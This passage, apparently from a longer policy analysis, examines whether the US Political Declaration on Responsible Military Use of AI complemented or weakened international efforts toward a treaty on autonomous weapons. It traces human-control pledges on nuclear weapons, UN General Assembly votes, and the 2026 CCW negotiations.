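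Depp also wrote, incorrectly, that the revision had "completely abandoned" the commitment to continue discussions and promote the practices, and other writers may have repeated the mistake. Both are still among the commitments at the end. The continued discussions are now specifically "among the endorsing States", which excludes China and Russia, although endorsing states also promise to engage the rest of the world.

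### Human control of nuclear weapons in other forums

The nuclear clause in the February 2023 text repeated a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in August 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These three were also the only nuclear-armed states to endorse the Declaration in 2023, so dropping the clause released none of them from that commitment. Israel joined in 2024, but it has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons and might well have refused a text that mentioned them.

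So the deletion cost little in direct commitments. What the United States lost was a way to press other nuclear powers, and it soon pursued that elsewhere. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia like the one it had made with Britain and France, as Fox News reported. Depp had suggested taking the issue to regular meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects the pledges that governments have made. The most important differ in what they cover:

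| Date | Who made the pledge | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use |
| September 2024 | Governments that adopted the Seoul blueprint | The same |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
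| 2026 | Russia | Human judgment plays "a decisive role", with no stages specified |
| May 2026 | United States under President Trump | Informing and executing the president's decisions |

GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not sign the Seoul blueprint, and that the White House had already disclosed that China refused to promise human control of nuclear weapons. But about two months later, Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that principle. It is unclear whether China preferred the narrower wording or preferred to deal with Washington directly. Either way, China accepted a version of the norm outside the Declaration, which weakens the claim that dropping the clause lost a chance to win China over.

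The nuclear powers have been less cooperative at the UN. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the nine opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either voted against the resolution or abstained.

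In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects the American vote to the Trump administration's hostility to global regulation of AI. The US delegation had objected to a companion resolution because it might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". This cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution but did not oppose the companion one. They may have disliked the nuclear resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or its demand for human control over entire command and communications systems. Voting against the resolution did not necessarily mean supporting letting AI launch missiles, and the United States reaffirmed its own pledge five months later.

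The loss of the February clause matters most in the early stages of a nuclear decision, which the Biden–Xi statement does not cover and where AI is already in use. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to interpret vast streams of data. The US pledge of May 2026 does extend to informing the president, but the association's factsheet notes that nuclear-armed states have agreed no definitions or limits for such uses and are not actively discussing how to put human control into practice.

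## Whether the Declaration complements or weakens the UN talks

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for almost a decade when the United States launched the Declaration, and a clear majority wanted a treaty. Critics say the Declaration made that treaty less likely. There were no international talks on AI in nuclear command and control that the Declaration could have disrupted.

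### The charge

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* records that on the day of the launch, Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called the Declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to create one. The coalition gave its reasons in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023). More than 80 states already wanted to negotiate new rules, and Latin American and Caribbean governments were about to meet in Costa Rica, where 33 of them went on to call for a binding agreement. A week before that meeting, the United States offered a text that prohibited nothing and set no limits on where or how long an autonomous weapon could operate.

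The coalition didn't explain how a voluntary text would hurt a treaty, but such a text could give governments a way to avoid negotiating one. A government under pressure to act on "killer robots" could endorse the Declaration, tell its parliament that it had acted, and stop pushing for anything stronger. The United States could point to the Declaration whenever other states asked it to negotiate.

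Noor's word "attempt" concerns motive rather than effect. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association also addressed motive, tracing the Declaration to the Geneva meetings, where many states had supported a binding ban. Bugos noted that the United States and other countries with advanced militaries had resisted negotiating one. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others had proposed such negotiations. This plausibly explains the timing, but Bugos cited no evidence of what officials intended. A simpler explanation for the Declaration's content is that most of it was already Pentagon policy.

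### The official answer

The State Department (2023) gave the clearest official reply within weeks. In written answers to the news site Breaking Defense in March 2023, it called the Declaration "complementary to, but independent of" the work of the Group of Governmental Experts. The United States used almost the same words in a 2024 submission to the UN.

The main argument that the Declaration complements the UN talks is that it has a wider scope. The Geneva group discusses one class of weapons, while the Declaration covers every military use of AI, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would do nothing about bad intelligence software. The scopes do differ, but both include autonomous weapons that use AI, and the two efforts have conflicting aims for those weapons. Steene and Jenks say one of the Declaration's goals is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly. A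 treaty that banned some weapons would take away part of that ability.

Defenders can also cite the last of the six commitments, which is "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" in other forums, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Austria could therefore endorse the Declaration and keep campaigning for a treaty without contradicting itself. But under the same clause, an endorsing state can also work against a treaty in Geneva without breaking its commitments.

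Officials also said that the Declaration gave governments a private place to work on implementation, which the Geneva talks did not. The 2024 submission calls it a "dedicated government-to-government forum", and Mallory Stewart, speaking to Breaking Defense, contrasted it with conferences that include activists. But the submission also praises the Geneva group for including civil society.

#### The draft articles of 2023

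The best evidence for the official answer is that the United States kept making proposals in Geneva. In May 2023, three months after launching the Declaration, it submitted "draft articles" on autonomous weapons with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to the 2024 submission, these would prohibit weapons designed to:

- target civilians or spread terror among them;
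- carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm;
- carry out attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, subject to conditions. A soldier who relied on a machine to select targets would have to do so in good faith and with due diligence, considering the machine's likely performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. States would have to provide controls that operators could readily understand, as well as training and rules of engagement.

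One complaint from the Stop Killer Robots coalition was that the Declaration was a significant step backwards from an earlier joint proposal in Geneva, in which the United States and five allies accepted that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited. The complaint is weakened because the Declaration did not replace that proposal. The State Department said in March that it would keep promoting the proposal, and the draft articles then contained explicit prohibitions.

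Still, the draft articles were far from what campaigners wanted. They were meant to clarify existing law, so they mostly prohibited what was already illegal. Stop Killer Robots, for example, would ban a drone that searches a trench line for soldiers and attacks them without human approval, because it targets people. The draft articles would allow an army to use that drone, provided that commanders aimed it at a lawful target and took feasible precautions. The group adopted neither the draft articles nor the rival proposals from other states and the chair.

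#### Talks outside Geneva

In the 2024 submission, the United States also said it was "strongly opposed" to parallel initiatives that might undermine the central role of the Geneva group, a position that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the official answer. It warned that efforts that left out interested states, or did not work by consensus, could fragment the discussion.

The Declaration is a parallel initiative with limited membership. US officials would reply, with some justification, that it covers a wider subject and does not prejudge questions about autonomous weapons. But US conduct supports the critics more than anything in the Declaration's text does. Washington wanted any treaty talks to stay in the one forum where it had a veto, while it pursued voluntary principles in whatever forum it chose.

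### Why Washington prefers guidelines

The United States opposed a treaty for reasons that did not depend on the Declaration. In 2023 the State Department argued that negotiations were likely to fail because governments still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It said it was better to settle first what international humanitarian law already requires, and that even supporters of a treaty should back this work as an intermediate step.

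The 2024 submission adds that existing law contains the applicable prohibitions and regulations, so states should look for gaps before writing new rules. It also warns that broad restrictions could lead to more civilian deaths by favoring old "dumb" weapons over more precise ones. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon covers Phalanx, a gun system that has defended ships against incoming missiles for decades, so a carelessly drafted ban could include it.

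The point about precision is a good argument against a sweeping ban but a weak one against a treaty with narrow prohibitions and exceptions for defensive systems. The Red Cross disagrees with Washington about gaps in the law. It says that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

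The argument about timing was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker each year. In a body that works by consensus, a government can withhold agreement on definitions and then cite the lack of agreement as a reason not to negotiate. Negotiators also normally settle definitions during a negotiation.

### The General Assembly votes

US votes on autonomous weapons changed with the administration. Under President Biden, the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in December 2023, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later it voted for a second, which set up consultations in New York. Neither resolution started treaty negotiations, so the United States could support both and still oppose a treaty. Under President Trump, the United States voted against the resolution of December 2025.

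In the next vote, on 29 October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The phrase "an instrument" leaves open whether the result would be binding, so the United States was opposing negotiations themselves, a harder line than preferring guidelines to a treaty.

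These votes are evidence against the claim that the Declaration persuaded governments to settle for less. The United States and Israel endorsed the Declaration and voted no. But at least half of the 58 endorsing states voted for negotiations, even assuming that all nine abstaining states and every absent UN member were endorsers. The true share is probably much higher.

### The September 2026 report

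The Group of Governmental Experts had spent more than two years on its chair's draft of possible elements of an agreement, known as the rolling text, when it met for the last time under its mandate at the start of September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that a majority supported the draft but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. A senior diplomat said the US position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments to support its position, which one diplomat took as a sign that it wanted a deal.

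The group did adopt a report, but a much weaker one. *The Washington Post* later reconstructed the final session from documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that reporting, US and Russian delegates made numerous changes over about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as others had, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The deletions included:

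- a requirement that autonomous systems work predictably and reliably;
- a provision on taking ethical considerations into account;
- a requirement that a human review targets selected by AI before a strike.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary, also attributes the deletions to the two governments jointly, so it is unclear which government insisted on which deletions.

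If the Declaration had complemented the UN talks, the United States should have had little trouble with the first two provisions. Reliability was already a Pentagon principle, which the Declaration adopted, and in 2024 the United States told the UN that it had launched the Declaration to make military AI "responsible, ethical". The same reasoning does not apply to the requirement for human review, which was never part of the Declaration.

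A defender could answer that a government may call reliability good practice and still object to the term in a text that could become a treaty, where an enemy's lawyers might use it. That would make the American position consistent, but it would also mean that Washington accepted the Declaration's standards partly because they were not binding. US negotiators may also have wanted to avoid language that would constrain the revised Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had not published by late September.

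### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what would follow the group's expired mandate. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (an additional treaty under the CCW) in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 30 days over two years. Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the outcome's legal status open. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a nonbinding agreement.

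The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the judgments are partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
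| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and nonbinding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
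| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia was responsible for the last change. It reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the opening day, after diplomats had expected it to try to stop the European Union from speaking as an observer.

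The United States' influence came earlier and is harder to separate from Russia's. Løvold describes both countries chipping away at the text while the majority made concessions to win them over. By 2:00 on Saturday the promise of a binding protocol was gone, as Washington wanted. Løvold reports a Russian objection to the 2:00 text but no American one. So the United States helped remove the commitment to a treaty, while Russia seems to have blocked even the weaker negotiation that was left.

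Løvold concludes that both governments "got what they had sought", but this is truer of Russia than of the United States. The United States had asked for five years and a definitely nonbinding agreement, and got a 2028 deadline and an instrument whose status is undecided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners thought the result achieved little, because any member can still veto a binding text in 2028.

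### Whether the Declaration caused any of this

US opposition to a treaty predates the Declaration. The United States was already among the states opposing a ban in 2019, and in 2021 it recommended a nonbinding code of conduct in Geneva. France and Germany had also proposed a voluntary text, a political declaration on autonomous weapons, to the Geneva group in 2017. The United States would almost certainly have opposed a treaty in 2026 even without the Declaration.

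Russia never endorsed the Declaration and would have blocked UN negotiations anyway. CCW members had also struggled to agree on new rules long before the Declaration's launch in 2023. They adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

The remaining possibility is that the Declaration weakened support among governments that favored a treaty, but it is hard to find any whose support weakened. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 80 states in favor of negotiating new rules in February 2023. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the campaign counted 130 in favor of a binding agreement, with about a dozen opposed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland endorsed the Declaration and then joined the proposal for a binding protocol within a year. Support might have grown faster or been more determined without the Declaration,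 but no government appears to have cited its endorsement as a reason to drop the treaty.

Britain, France and Germany are the most likely candidates, because they endorsed the Declaration and were willing in November to leave the legal status open. But France and Germany were already looking for a middle way in their 2017 proposal, well before the United States offered one.

The Declaration gave American diplomats something constructive to talk about. When Breaking Defense asked about the Costa Rica communiqué in 2023, the State Department explained why it was too early for a treaty and, in the same answer, presented the Declaration as a foundation for dialogue. It noted that this was a broader subject. Even so, having the Declaration to offer made the United States look better as it refused a treaty. This benefit probably faded after January 2025, when Washington stopped promoting the Declaration.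 In autumn 2026 it based its case against a treaty on existing law.

The evidence that the Declaration helped the Geneva talks is just as thin. In 2024 the United States said the Declaration would be "complementing and supporting" the group's work, but the group's results show no obvious trace of such support, and the September deletions were at odds with it.

The charge could become more serious if treaty supporters give up on consensus. Løvold argues that they will now have to go elsewhere. Some have long favored the General Assembly or a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine convention. No single state could block a treaty there, so its strength would depend on how many governments joined. Endorsing states close to Washington would then have to choose between signing a treaty the United States rejects and pointing to the voluntary principles they have already accepted.
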